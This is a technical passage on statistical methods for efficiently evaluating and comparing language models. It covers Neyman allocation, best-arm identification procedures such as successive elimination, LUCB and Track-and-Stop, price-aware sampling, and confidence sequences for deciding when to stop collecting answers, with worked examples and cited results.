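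Most models on right-or-wrong benchmarks are about equally noisy. For A and B, the pilot would need roughly 430 answers before its split was better on average than an equal one, and even the perfect split saves only 0.1%. The rule would help more for accuracies of 0.99 and 0.95, but a small pilot doesn't help there either. If each model answers ten pilot questions, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 96%. That model's estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula would collect no more answers from it. Cai and Rafi's version of the rule returns to an equal split when this happens.

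They also tried three ways to make the rule safer. The first tests whether the noise levels differ and uses an equal split unless it finds a difference. The other two always move the estimated split part of the way towards an equal one. The version that seemed to work best raises the estimated ratio of standard deviations to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the ordinary rule and a power of 0 gives an equal split. For example, with a power of 0.5, an estimated ratio of 4 becomes 2, and the noisier model gets 67% of the answers instead of 80%.

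*Simple regret* is the difference between the true mean of the best arm and that of the arm the procedure picks. *Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (2024) proves that, for two arms with unknown variances, Neyman allocation achieves the smallest possible worst-case simple regret as the budget grows, including the constant factor. With enough data, then, not knowing the variances stops affecting the worst-case regret.

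Neyman allocation is also optimal when each observation has a cost and the experimenter can stop at any time. Adusumilli (2026), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, looked for the policy that minimizes worst-case loss, counting both the cost of sampling and the harm from choosing the worse of two treatments. *Optimal tests following sequential experiments* (2023) gives the solution. The first treatment's share of the sample is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₀), where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the first and second treatments, and sampling stops once a scaled difference between the two averages crosses a fixed threshold. The choice of what to sample next therefore doesn't depend on which treatment is ahead. Because the policy is designed to minimize worst-case loss, it doesn't guarantee a chosen error rate δ.

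### Dividing answers among questions

Benchmark questions differ in noise far more than models do. A model may always get one question right, always get another wrong, and get a third right half the time. Compared with equal allocation, Neyman allocation can cut the variance by at most half with two groups, but to as little as 1/k with k equally weighted groups. More precise averages also make it easier to choose between models. If the variance of both models' averages falls by a fifth, so does the number of answers needed to tell the models apart.

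The evaluator still has to find out which questions are noisy. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, cheaper model for this, with the aim of reducing the number of answers that an expert has to label as right or wrong. The smaller model answers every question ten times. If its answers all mean the same thing, the question is probably easy to predict, and if their meanings differ, it is probably noisy. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. The method puts questions with zero entropy in one group and divides the rest into four groups by entropy.

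It then estimates the noise of each group from how often the small model agrees with itself, and adds 0.75 to the estimate. The estimate is at most 0.5, so no group gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another, which limits the effect of misleading signals from the small model. The method weights each group's average by the group's size, so the score is unbiased however the labels are divided, and a bad division only makes it less precise.

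The table compares the number of labels needed to reach the same precision as randomly chosen questions.

| Benchmark | Model under test | Random questions | Neyman-style allocation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
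| MMBench (images and text) | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

In a further test on MMLU-Redux, Liu and colleagues measured how much each step contributed. Labeling the groups in proportion to their size gave a squared error about 9% lower than random sampling. Allocating labels by estimated noise increased the reduction to 16%, and using the true noise would have given 17%. The savings are in expert labels and don't include the compute used to run the small model ten times on every question. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as multiple-choice letters.

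Another approach learns the noise from the labels. One extra label in a group that already has m labels reduces the variance in proportion to N²σ²/(m(m + 1)). If the evaluator knew the true σ, always choosing the group with the largest reduction would give the best possible division of labels at every step. This can fail badly when σ is estimated. If the first few labels in a group are all the same, its estimated noise is zero, so it gets no more labels and its average stays imprecise.

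Morikawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a range of plausible variances for each group. Before each label, their method draws one variance at random from each group's range, which is called posterior sampling, and picks the group with the largest reduction according to those draws. A group with few labels has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another label. They proved that the shares converge to Neyman's as the number of labels grows.

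They tested it on online comments from the CivilComments dataset, with a text classifier instead of a language model. They divided the comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31.2% of the least confident group and 2.1% of the most confident group. Of 2,000 labels, the ideal division gave 703 to the least confident group, posterior sampling gave it 695, and the procedure with estimated variances gave it 1,506. The table shows the squared error of each method compared with the ideal division.

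| Method | 100 labels | 600 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per group | 1.01 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Pilot, then estimated Neyman allocation | 1.32 | 4.73 | 15.73 |
| Estimated largest reduction, one label at a time | 1.79 | 9.48 | 33.60 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

The two methods in the middle rows look worse relative to the ideal division as the budget grows, because the ideal division keeps getting more precise while the groups they neglect hardly improve. Even the best method is only moderately better than sampling equal numbers from each group, which requires no estimates. Morikawa and colleagues warn that aiming for a precise overall average can leave few labels for small groups that matter for safety or fairness, and recommend a minimum number per group.

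### Repeated answers to the same question

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. If the benchmark represents a larger pool of questions, as in the running example, asking new questions is better than repeating old ones. Suppose the true success rates of individual questions have variance τ², and repeated answers to the same question have average variance s². With n questions and m answers to each, the variance of the average score is (τ² + s²/m)/n. For a fixed total of C = nm answers, this equals (mτ² + s²)/C, which is smallest when m is 1.

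Repetition does make sense if only the benchmark's own questions matter, since each question's success rate is then part of the answer. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, also recommend it for measuring how much a model's performance depends on wording. Their method puts each question to the model a few times in different phrasings, estimates the standard deviation for each question, and divides the remaining budget in proportion to those estimates. If the benchmark is too large for the budget, they suggest using fewer questions, with at least three phrasings of each. But three answers are a weak basis for dividing the remaining budget. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time will give three right or three wrong answers in a row 52% of the time, which makes the estimated noise zero.

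Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, measured how much Neyman allocation can reduce variance on fixed benchmarks. They ran six Qwen models on 1,418 questions in 18 groups and collected 1,024 answers from each model to each question. They used the resulting, nearly exact success rates to simulate smaller evaluations. They excluded one of the 108 combinations of model and question group because its results never varied. If the evaluator knew the true noise of every question, Neyman allocation would cut the variance to about 40% of its value under equal repetition.

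Their own method starts with a pilot of four answers per question when the budget is eight per question, and about 16 when it is 64. It then uses the pilot results from the whole benchmark to estimate each question's noise. Four right answers out of four probably mean low noise if most questions in the benchmark are always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, but they are weaker evidence if success rates are more mixed. The estimate is never exactly zero. The table shows the average variance as a percentage of the variance under equal repetition.

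| Answers per question | Neyman with true noise | Neyman with plain pilot estimates | Shen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.7% | 94.3% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 92.6% | 80.1% |
| 32 | 39.5% | 91.9% | 73.0% |
| 64 | 39.3% | 91.5% | 66.4% |

The plain estimates did poorly even though Shen and colleagues chose their pilot sizes after seeing the results, which gave those estimates an unfair advantage. If a question's pilot answers were all right or all wrong, it usually got only one more answer, even if its true noise was substantial. Shen and colleagues' method did worse than equal repetition on only one combination of model and benchmark, by at most 2.4%.

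A pilot also adds delay, because the evaluator has to wait for its slowest answers before allocating the remaining answers among the questions. Shen and colleagues reduced the delay by starting some later answers early, based on partial pilot results. With 64 answers per question, their method took 6.6% longer than equal repetition, which would have needed about 43% more time to reach the same precision. With eight answers per question, their method took 11% longer, and repeating every question slightly more often was faster.

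A grader may also give the same answer different scores when it marks it again. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, studies how to divide a budget among several automatic judges with known prices and unknown noise. Their method biases its variance estimates to keep the division stable, and they proved that its error matches that of the best division except for terms that matter less as the budget grows. The method reduces random variation in the judges' scores, but correcting a judge that consistently favors one model requires human checks. A later section derives a similar rule for those checks.

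## Dividing evaluations among three or more models

Neyman allocation depends only on noise. That is enough for two models, because every answer helps to compare them. With more models it can waste most of the answers, so good shares have to depend on the gaps between models as well. If all four models in the running example were equally noisy, Neyman allocation would give each of them 25% of the answers, although a few dozen from D would show that it is not the best. With the true noise levels, D gets the largest share, 27.6%, and A gets the smallest, 22.5%, because right-or-wrong scores are noisiest when accuracy is near 50%.

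### Working out the best shares

Suppose the four models are equally noisy, and let w stand for a model's share of the answers. On average, each answer collected adds this much evidence against the possibility that a given rival is better than A:

Δ² / (2σ²(1/w_A + 1/w_r)),

where Δ is the rival's gap and w_r is its share. A test can end only when the evidence against every rival is strong enough, so the sampler should make the smallest of these three numbers as large as possible. Two conditions determine the shares that do this.

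Under the *equal-evidence condition*, evidence against every rival must build up at the same rate. If it built up faster against D than against B, the sampler could speed up the slowest comparison by collecting fewer answers from D and more from B.

The *balance condition* determines the leader's share. Answers from A count in all three comparisons, while answers from a rival count in only one. Suppose the sampler takes slightly more answers from A and cuts each rival's answers just enough to keep the evidence against it unchanged. To keep 1/w_A + 1/w_r constant, each extra answer from A replaces (w_r/w_A)² answers from the rival. If the replaced answers add up to more than one, the trade saves money, and if they add up to less than one, the opposite trade does. At the best shares they add up to exactly one, so

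w_A² = w_B² + w_C² + w_D².

To solve the two conditions together, let x be a rival's share divided by A's share. The equal-evidence condition makes Δ²x/(1 + x) the same number λ for every rival, so x = λ/(Δ² − λ). The balance condition requires the squares of the three x values to add up to 1. Trying values of λ until they do gives λ = 0.000798, so x is 0.996 for B, 0.087 for C and 0.020 for D. Adding 1 for A gives a total of 2.103, and dividing each value by this total gives the shares.

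| Model | Best share | Answers at the 5% minimum | Answers with equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47.5% | 1,062 | 1,060 |
| B | 47.4% | 1,058 | 1,060 |
| C | 4.1% | 92 | 1,060 |
| D | 1.0% | 22 | 1,060 |
| Total | 100% | 2,234 | 4,240 |

The characteristic time is 2σ²/(w_A λ), or about 843, compared with 1,600 for equal sampling. A and B need almost the same number of answers under both plans, so the saving of about 2,000 answers comes from C and D.

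A and B get nearly equal shares because B is the only close rival. With many close rivals, the leader needs far more answers than any one of them. If nine rivals are equally far behind, the leader gets √9 = 3 times as many answers as each rival under the balance condition, or 25% of the total compared with 8.3%.

### Earlier work on simulation

Engineers faced the same problem when they used simulations to compare designs for factories or computer networks, because each run takes computing time. *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization* (Chen, Lin, Yücesan and colleagues, 2000) proposed a rule called *optimal computing budget allocation* (OCBA) for normally distributed results and a large fixed budget. To simplify the problem, the rule treats the leader's average as if it were already precise. Each rival then gets answers in proportion to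 σ²/Δ², and the balance condition sets the leader's share. In the running example, the shares are 45.8%, 45.2%, 7.2% and 1.8%, which require about 4% more answers than the best shares.

Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, derived the best shares without this simplification and without assuming normal distributions. Their tool was large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare event falls as the sample grows. If each model's share is fixed in advance, the probability of picking the wrong one falls exponentially with the budget, and they looked for the shares that make it fall fastest. Li and Wan (2026), in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, give the resulting conditions for normal scores with unequal noise. The evidence against every rival must again be equal, now with σ²/w in place of 1/w, and the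 balance condition becomes

(w_A/σ_A)² = Σ (w_r/σ_r)²,

where the sum runs over the rivals. With a single rival, this says that the two shares are proportional to the two standard deviations, which is Neyman allocation.

For normal scores with known noise, the division of evaluations that makes the error probability fall fastest with a fixed budget is also the best division with fixed confidence. For right-or-wrong scores, the two divisions differ slightly because their calculations use the KL divergence in opposite directions.

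Scores also need some known limit. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (2015) proves that if scores can be arbitrarily large and nothing else is known about them, every procedure with a guaranteed error rate below one half needs an infinite number of samples on average. This holds even if the best option is known to lead by a certain margin, because a tiny chance of an enormous score can make a weak option the best, and no reasonable number of ordinary results can rule that out. Right-or-wrong answers and grades on a fixed scale avoid the problem. A score such as money saved per task needs a cap, or a known bound on how often extreme values occur.

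### Sampling in proportion to variance

Some methods for three or more arms sample each arm in proportion to its variance σ² instead of its standard deviation σ. Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* that this can beat Neyman allocation by an arbitrarily large factor. In their comparison, the budget is fixed, the variances are known, and all the rivals trail the best arm by the same gap. The best arm and one rival are noisy, while the many other rivals have little noise.

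Suppose the two noisy arms, which are the hardest to tell apart, have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a hundred quiet arms have 0.1. Neyman allocation gives the two noisy arms 7% of the samples, while variance-proportional sampling gives them 24%. Neyman allocation therefore needs about 3.3 times as many samples to reach the same very small error probability. As the number of quiet arms grows, this factor approaches the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 4 here and has no upper limit in general.

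The equal-evidence condition explains this result because it requires rivals with the same gap to have equally precise averages. σ²/w must therefore be the same for each rival, which makes w proportional to σ². Variance-proportional sampling divides answers correctly among these tied rivals but gives the leader too few. In this example, the best shares need a further 17% fewer samples.

Neither rule accounts for the gaps. In the running example, variance-proportional sampling gives D 30% of the answers and A 20%, an even worse split than Neyman allocation gives. With two models, variance-proportional sampling needs exactly as many answers as an equal split.

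### Successive elimination

The best way to divide evaluations depends on the models' true scores, which the evaluator is trying to find out. The simplest solution is successive elimination. In each round, every remaining model answers one question. The method then computes a confidence interval for each model's accuracy and drops any model whose interval lies wholly below the leader's.

Jamieson and Nowak give a short proof that this works. They use intervals that all hold at once, for every model and after every round, with a probability that can be set close to 1. While the intervals hold, the best model can't fall wholly below another, so the procedure never drops it. A rival with gap Δ has to go once its interval is narrow compared with Δ, which takes a number of rounds of the order of

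(1/Δ²) log(n log(1/Δ²)/δ),

where n is the number of models. Adding this up over the rivals gives a total within a factor of about log n of the best possible.

If every average matched its true value and the procedure used the most efficient test, it would eliminate D first, then C, then B. The final shares would be 45.5% each for A and B, 7.3% for C and 1.8% for D, and it would need about 4% more answers than the minimum. This excess is larger when many rivals are close to the leader. With 99 tied rivals, the best shares give the leader about ten times as many answers as each rival, but successive elimination samples all 100 models equally until the end and needs about 67% more answers than the minimum.

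Successive elimination needs almost no computing, and an evaluator can send a whole round of questions to all the remaining models at once. More refined versions remove the log n factor from the theoretical bound, but they aren't necessarily better in practice. Jamieson and Nowak tested one, exponential-gap elimination, and found it barely better than sampling every arm equally until the intervals separated.

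### LUCB

LUCB concentrates on the closest comparison from the start. In each round it takes one answer from the current leader and one from whichever other model has the highest upper confidence bound, and it stops when their intervals no longer overlap. A model can have a high upper bound because it scores well or because it has few answers, so LUCB eventually samples a neglected model again.

The leader gets half of the answers. If the running example continued long enough, A would get 50%, B 46%, C 3% and D just under 1%.

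To bound the number of rounds, Jamieson and Nowak use the point halfway between the two best models, 0.78 in the running example. A is settled once its interval lies above 0.78, and a rival is settled once its interval lies below it. As long as all the intervals contain the true values and the procedure hasn't stopped, at least one of the two models it samples is unsettled. Each model settles after a limited number of answers, so the number of rounds is limited too. With high probability, the total number of answers has the same order as for successive elimination, but the proof doesn't bound the average.

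They also simulated six arms with means evenly spaced from 1 to 0. Successive elimination removed the arms one at a time, and its sampling pattern did little to show which was best until late in the run. LUCB soon sampled the best arm much more often than any other. An evaluator who may have to stop early for lack of money would learn more from LUCB.

LUCB also needs very little computing, but each pair of answers must be scored before it can choose the next pair. Its stopping test is stricter than necessary, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is already clear. For very small δ, this roughly doubles the number of answers needed. The next section describes a better test.

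### Track-and-Stop

Track-and-Stop, introduced by Garivier and Kaufmann, calculates the best shares directly. After each answer it goes through three steps:

1. It computes the best shares as if the current averages were the true accuracies.
2. It compares each model's number of answers with its target and samples the model that is furthest behind.
3. It checks whether the evidence against every rival has passed the stopping threshold.

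The averages can be badly wrong at the start. If B gets its first few questions wrong, the estimated best shares give it very few answers, so its low average takes a long time to correct. Track-and-Stop prevents this with *forced exploration*. Whenever any of the K models has fewer than √t − K/2 answers after t answers in all, the procedure samples the model with the fewest answers. After 2,234 answers in the running example, each model must have at least 45. D's best share is only 22 answers, so forced exploration adds about two dozen answers from D. Garivier and Kaufmann found that forced exploration rarely makes a difference in simulations. Without it, however, the procedure may never stop if the second and third models are exactly tied.

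They proved that the shares converge to the best ones, which lets the procedure reach the lower bound as δ goes to 0.

The stopping rule matters because the same sampling method is less safe with a fixed budget. Li and Wan proved that if the shares of evaluations a procedure gives each model converge to the optimal shares on every problem, its error probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the budget grows. Their result covers right-or-wrong scores and normally distributed scores with unknown variance, for any number of models. With equal sampling, the error probability does fall exponentially.

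The problem comes from lucky streaks. Suppose D's first grades happen to be high and almost identical. D then appears to be the best model, with very little noise in its grades, so the estimated best shares give it very few further answers, and the budget can run out before more grades correct the mistake. Because such a streak needs only a few answers, it does not become rare fast enough as the budget grows. Li and Wan reserve a fixed fraction of the budget for equal sampling. With three or more models, combining this with the estimated best shares can beat equal sampling of the whole budget. With fixed confidence, the stopping rule keeps the error rate below δ however the procedure samples, so a misleading start makes the test longer.

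### Top-two sampling

Top-two methods also pick a leader and a challenger, but they sample only one of them at a time. Daniel Russo proposed the approach in 2016. His version, top-two Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each model, based on the answers so far. It draws one value at random from each range, and the model with the highest value becomes the leader. With probability β, usually one half, the procedure samples the leader. Otherwise it repeats the draws until a different model has the highest value, and samples that model as the challenger.

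This satisfies the equal-evidence condition in the long run without calculating any shares. A rival with little evidence against it often ranks first in the repeated draws, so it gets more answers until the evidence against it matches the evidence against the other rivals.

β sets the leader's share of the answers, and one half is rarely the best value. In 2017, Chao Qin, Diego Klabjan and Russo studied a closely related rule for normally distributed scores. They proved that, as δ shrinks, the number of answers it needs approaches the minimum for any procedure that gives the leader the share β. With β at one half, this minimum is never more than twice the overall minimum, because the best plan can be changed into an equal split by adding answers to the leader or to the rivals as a group, whichever has fewer. The added answers never weaken the evidence, and the total at most doubles.

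In the running example, the loss is tiny, with a characteristic time of 845 instead of 843. With 99 tied rivals the loss is about 67%, the same as for successive elimination. Later versions reduce it by adjusting β during the test.

Repeating the draws can be slow near the end of a test. When the probability that any other model is best has fallen to 0.1%, finding a challenger takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Picking the rival with the least evidence against it is faster, because it takes only one comparison per rival. The better of the two versions of Track-and-Stop that Garivier and Kaufmann tested picks its challenger this way, and uses the estimated best shares to decide whether to sample the leader or the challenger.

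### How much the choice of procedure matters

The table gives each model's final share of the evaluations under four rules in the running example, and the number of answers that would be needed for a 5% error rate if the procedure used those shares from the start.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Minimum answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4,240 |
| Successive elimination | 45.5% | 45.5% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 2,330 |
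| Top-two with β = ½ | 50% | 44.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 2,240 |
| Best shares | 47.5% | 47.4% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 2,230 |

Most of the saving comes from sampling few answers from C and D, and the exact number matters little. This is typical when the best model has one close rival.

Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations separately show the effects of the shares and the stopping test. The table gives the average number of pulls at δ = 0.1 for the four right-or-wrong arms discussed earlier and for a second set of five.

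| Procedure | Means 0.50, 0.45, 0.43, 0.40 | Means 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop, leader or challenger | 3,968 | 1,370 |
| Track-and-Stop, standard | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Elimination with a likelihood-ratio test | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| LUCB with confidence intervals | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| Elimination with confidence intervals | 9,590 | 3,334 |

On the first set, replacing the confidence intervals with a likelihood-ratio test cut the number of pulls elimination needed by more than half. Track-and-Stop improved on that by only 12%, so the test mattered much more here than how the pulls were divided. On the second set, elimination needed more than twice as many pulls as Track-and-Stop even with the better test. Garivier and Kaufmann point out that elimination samples the last two arms equally, while the best plan gives the top arm 34% of the pulls and the second 25%. This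 can't fully explain the gap, because for very small δ the unequal shares would save only about 12% of the pulls.

Track-and-Stop needs far more computing than the simpler methods. In 1,000 simulated runs with three normally distributed arms, Track-and-Stop took 2,410 seconds and a version of LUCB took 82 (Kanarios, Zhang and Ying, 2024, *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*). Track-and-Stop's 2.4 seconds per test is still trivial when a single answer from an agent can take minutes, and an evaluator can reduce the computing by updating the shares only once per batch of answers.

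For a handful of models, successive elimination with a likelihood-ratio test is a sensible default, particularly if the evaluator wants to run many questions in parallel. A top-two method or Track-and-Stop is better when several models are about equally close behind the leader.

### Models with different prices

The methods so far minimize the number of answers, but an evaluator usually cares about the bill. When answers from different models cost different amounts, the balance condition has to compare money instead of answers. If c is the price of an answer and n is the number of answers, the condition for equally noisy models becomes

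c_A n_A² = Σ c_r n_r²,

and the equal-evidence condition stays the same. With two models, this gives numbers of answers in proportion to 1/√c, the square-root rule from the previous section.

Suppose an answer from A costs $4 and an answer from any other model costs $1. The table compares three plans that collect the same minimum evidence for a 5% error rate.

| Plan | A | B | C | D | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
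| Equal sampling | 1,060 | 1,060 | 1,060 | 1,060 | $7,420 |
| Fewest answers | 1,062 | 1,058 | 92 | 22 | $5,420 |
| Lowest cost | 795 | 1,588 | 95 | 22 | $4,890 |

The cheapest plan uses about 270 more answers than the plan with the fewest, but it costs 10% less because it replaces some of A's answers with cheaper ones from B. Most of the saving over equal sampling comes from dropping C and D early.

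Kanarios and colleagues proved a lower bound on the expected cost of any δ-correct procedure. It has the same form as the bound on the number of answers, with each model's evidence divided by its price, and the shares now describe spending. For two normally distributed arms with a standard deviation of 1, the least cost for small δ is about

(2(√c₁ + √c₂)²/Δ²) × log(1/δ).

Their procedure CTAS, a version of Track-and-Stop, reaches the general bound as δ goes to 0. It estimates each arm's average price along with its score, so it doesn't need to know the prices in advance, and they can vary from one pull to the next. This is useful for agents, whose cost per question often isn't known until they have finished. The proof assumes that every pull costs at least some fixed positive amount.

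In one test of CTAS, the three arms had mean scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 and average prices of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ordinary Track-and-Stop divided its pulls 46%, 46% and 8%, while CTAS used 23%, 72% and 5%. According to the formulas for very small δ, the best price-aware plan costs about 22% less than the plan with the fewest pulls.

They also designed a simpler successive elimination method, Chernoff Overlap. It pulls the remaining arm with the smallest value of √c × n and drops an arm when the evidence against it is strong enough. They proved that it reaches the lowest possible cost for two normally distributed arms, but have no such proof for three or more. In simulations its cost was close to that of CTAS and sometimes lower, partly because its elimination rule stops earlier and with less confidence. It completed the 1,000 timed runs in 85 seconds, compared with 1,712 for CTAS.

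In this setup, price affects only how the procedure tests the models, and the winner is the model with the highest score. That suits an evaluator whose budget is tight during testing but who will later use whichever model is best. If price also matters after the choice, the evaluator should include it in the score, for example by subtracting a fixed amount for each dollar an answer costs. This changes the gaps between the models' scores and can change which model is best.

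## Knowing when to stop

An evaluator needs a rule for when to stop collecting answers, as well as a sampling rule. If they recompute an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models after every answer, and stop once it excludes zero, they will pick the wrong model far more than 5% of the time when the models are close.

### Checking an ordinary interval repeatedly

Suppose A and B are equally accurate. If the evaluator checks once, at a sample size fixed in advance, a 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy wrongly excludes zero 5% of the time. Each further check raises the probability of a false winner. The table shows this probability for different numbers of equally spaced checks, treating the averages as normally distributed.

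| Number of checks | Chance of finding a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The probability of a false alarm rises more slowly as the test goes on, because each new answer changes the averages less, but it reaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of checks. If B were better than A by a tiny margin, about half of these false alarms would favor A, so an evaluator who checked 1,000 times would choose the wrong model about 26% of the time.

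### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each answer, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P(θ lies outside Cₜ for some t) ≤ α,

where θ is the true value, Cₜ is the interval after t answers and α is the error rate. An ordinary 95% interval only has a 95% chance of being right at one time fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can look after every answer and stop for any reason, and the final interval is still valid.

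Confidence sequences rely on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, plays only fair games and never borrows. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the play continues. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. Fair games keep the average fortune at $1, but if the chance of reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, the average would be above $1.

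The likelihood ratio from the earlier coin example behaves like such a fortune. Each head multiplies it by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8. If the coin is fair, these factors average to 1, so the game is fair and the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the ratio tends to grow and eventually passes 20.

One way to build a confidence sequence for a model's accuracy is to imagine a gambler for each possible value, who starts with $1 and bets against that value. After each answer, the interval consists of the values whose gamblers still have less than $20. The gambler betting against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the interval contains the true value throughout with probability at least 95%.

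Each gambler has to decide how to bet without knowing the true accuracy. Kaufmann and Koolen (2018), in *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, trace the usual solution to Herbert Robbins, who in 1970 spread the bet over all the alternatives. An average of fair games is also fair, so Ville's inequality still applies. For n normally distributed scores with known standard deviation σ, spreading the bet according to a normal distribution gives the interval

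average ± (σ/n) × √((n + ρ) log((n + ρ)/(ρα²))),

where ρ is a positive number that the evaluator chooses beforehand to make the interval narrowest around the expected sample size. The table uses σ = 0.4 and ρ = 300.

| Answers | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.078 | ±0.200 |
| 1,000 | ±0.025 | ±0.039 |
| 10,000 | ±0.008 | ±0.013 |

At 1,000 answers, the confidence sequence is about 60% wider than the ordinary interval, so it takes roughly two and a half times as many answers to reach the same precision.

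### Two stopping rules

The simplest valid rule is *separation of intervals*. The evaluator gives each of the K models a confidence sequence with error rate δ/K (for example, 1.25% for four models when δ = 5%) and stops when the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others. The probability that any interval ever misses its model's true value is at most δ, and if none does, the leader at stopping is the best model. This guarantee holds under any sampling rule.

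Separation is wasteful because it guards against both averages being wrong by the full width of their intervals, in opposite directions, at the same moment. The *generalised likelihood ratio* rule avoids this by testing each pair of models directly. It compares how well two kinds of explanation fit the answers so far, one in which the leader a is at least as good as rival b and one in which b is at least as good as a. Garivier and Kaufmann give the logarithm of the ratio as

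Z = Nₐ kl(μ̂ₐ, μ̂) + N_b kl(μ̂_b, μ̂),

where Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of answers, μ̂ₐ and μ̂_b are the two averages, and μ̂ is the average of all the answers from both models together. The test stops when Z is above a threshold β(t, δ) for every rival, where t is the total number of answers from all the models.

If the scores are normally distributed with equal noise, Z is half the square of the number of standard errors between the two averages. An ordinary 95% interval for the difference excludes zero when the averages are more than 1.96 standard errors apart, so checking it repeatedly amounts to using a fixed threshold of 1.92 for Z. A valid threshold has to be higher. If the test has no time limit, the threshold also has to grow, because random fluctuations keep pushing Z to new highs, though these highs grow only at the rate of log log t.

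### The running example

Garivier and Kaufmann used the threshold log((1 + log t)/δ) in their simulations. With the best shares, each answer adds an average of 1/843 to the evidence against every rival. The table compares the evidence with this threshold and with a higher one, log(2t(K − 1)/δ), which they proved safe for right-or-wrong scores.

| Answers | Evidence against each rival | Threshold in simulations | Proved threshold |
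|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 11.7 |
| 2,230 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| 4,410 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| 11,950 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 14.2 |

With the lower threshold, the test stops after about 4,400 answers, twice the minimum of 2,230. The minimum requires 2.65 units of evidence, while the lower threshold requires 5.2, which is log(1/δ), or 3.0, plus 2.2 to allow for repeated checks. With the proved threshold, the test needs about 11,950 answers. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) gives the same calculation, in which the stopping time for small δ is the smallest t that is at least T\*(μ) times the threshold.

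### Which thresholds have a proof

Garivier and Kaufmann write that no proof yet supports the threshold log((1 + log t)/δ), although they found it too cautious in practice. Simulations give good evidence that it keeps the error rate below δ, but this is not guaranteed.

The proved threshold contains a factor of t because the likelihood ratio uses the accuracies that best fit the answers, which can't be known beforehand. The proof instead averages the probability of the results over all possible accuracies. For n right-or-wrong answers from one model, the probability under the best-fitting accuracy is at most 2√n times this average. For two models together, the factor is at most 2t.

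Kaufmann and Koolen proved that a threshold that grows more slowly, as log log t, is also safe. With four models and δ = 0.05, it is 6 log(1 + log(t/2)) plus a constant of about 22. Because the constant is so large, this threshold falls below log(2t(K − 1)/δ) only after about 10¹⁷ answers. The running example would need about 30,000 answers with it.

A simpler method with a proof does much better here. In successive elimination, the remaining models have all answered equally often, so the evaluator can subtract one model's nth score from another's and apply Robbins's interval to the series of differences. The best model is compared with three others, so each comparison gets an error rate of δ/3. The procedure drops a model when the interval for its difference from another model lies entirely below zero. The table gives the number of answers each rule needs in the running example if the averages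 stay close to their true values, with ρ = 300 wherever Robbins's interval is used.

| Stopping rule | Proved? | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, threshold log((1 + log t)/δ) | No | 4,400 |
| Elimination with confidence sequences for differences, σ = 0.4 known | Yes, for normal scores | 5,300 |
| The same, with σ = 0.5, the highest possible for right-or-wrong scores | Yes, for right-or-wrong scores | 8,200 |
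| Elimination by separation of intervals, σ = 0.4 known | Yes, for normal scores | 11,000 |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold log(2t(K − 1)/δ) | Yes, for right-or-wrong scores | 11,950 |
| Likelihood ratio, Kaufmann and Koolen's threshold | Yes, for right-or-wrong scores and many others | 30,000 |

At 85 cents an answer, collecting 8,200 answers instead of 11,950 saves about $3,200. Elimination saves less when many rivals are close to the leader.

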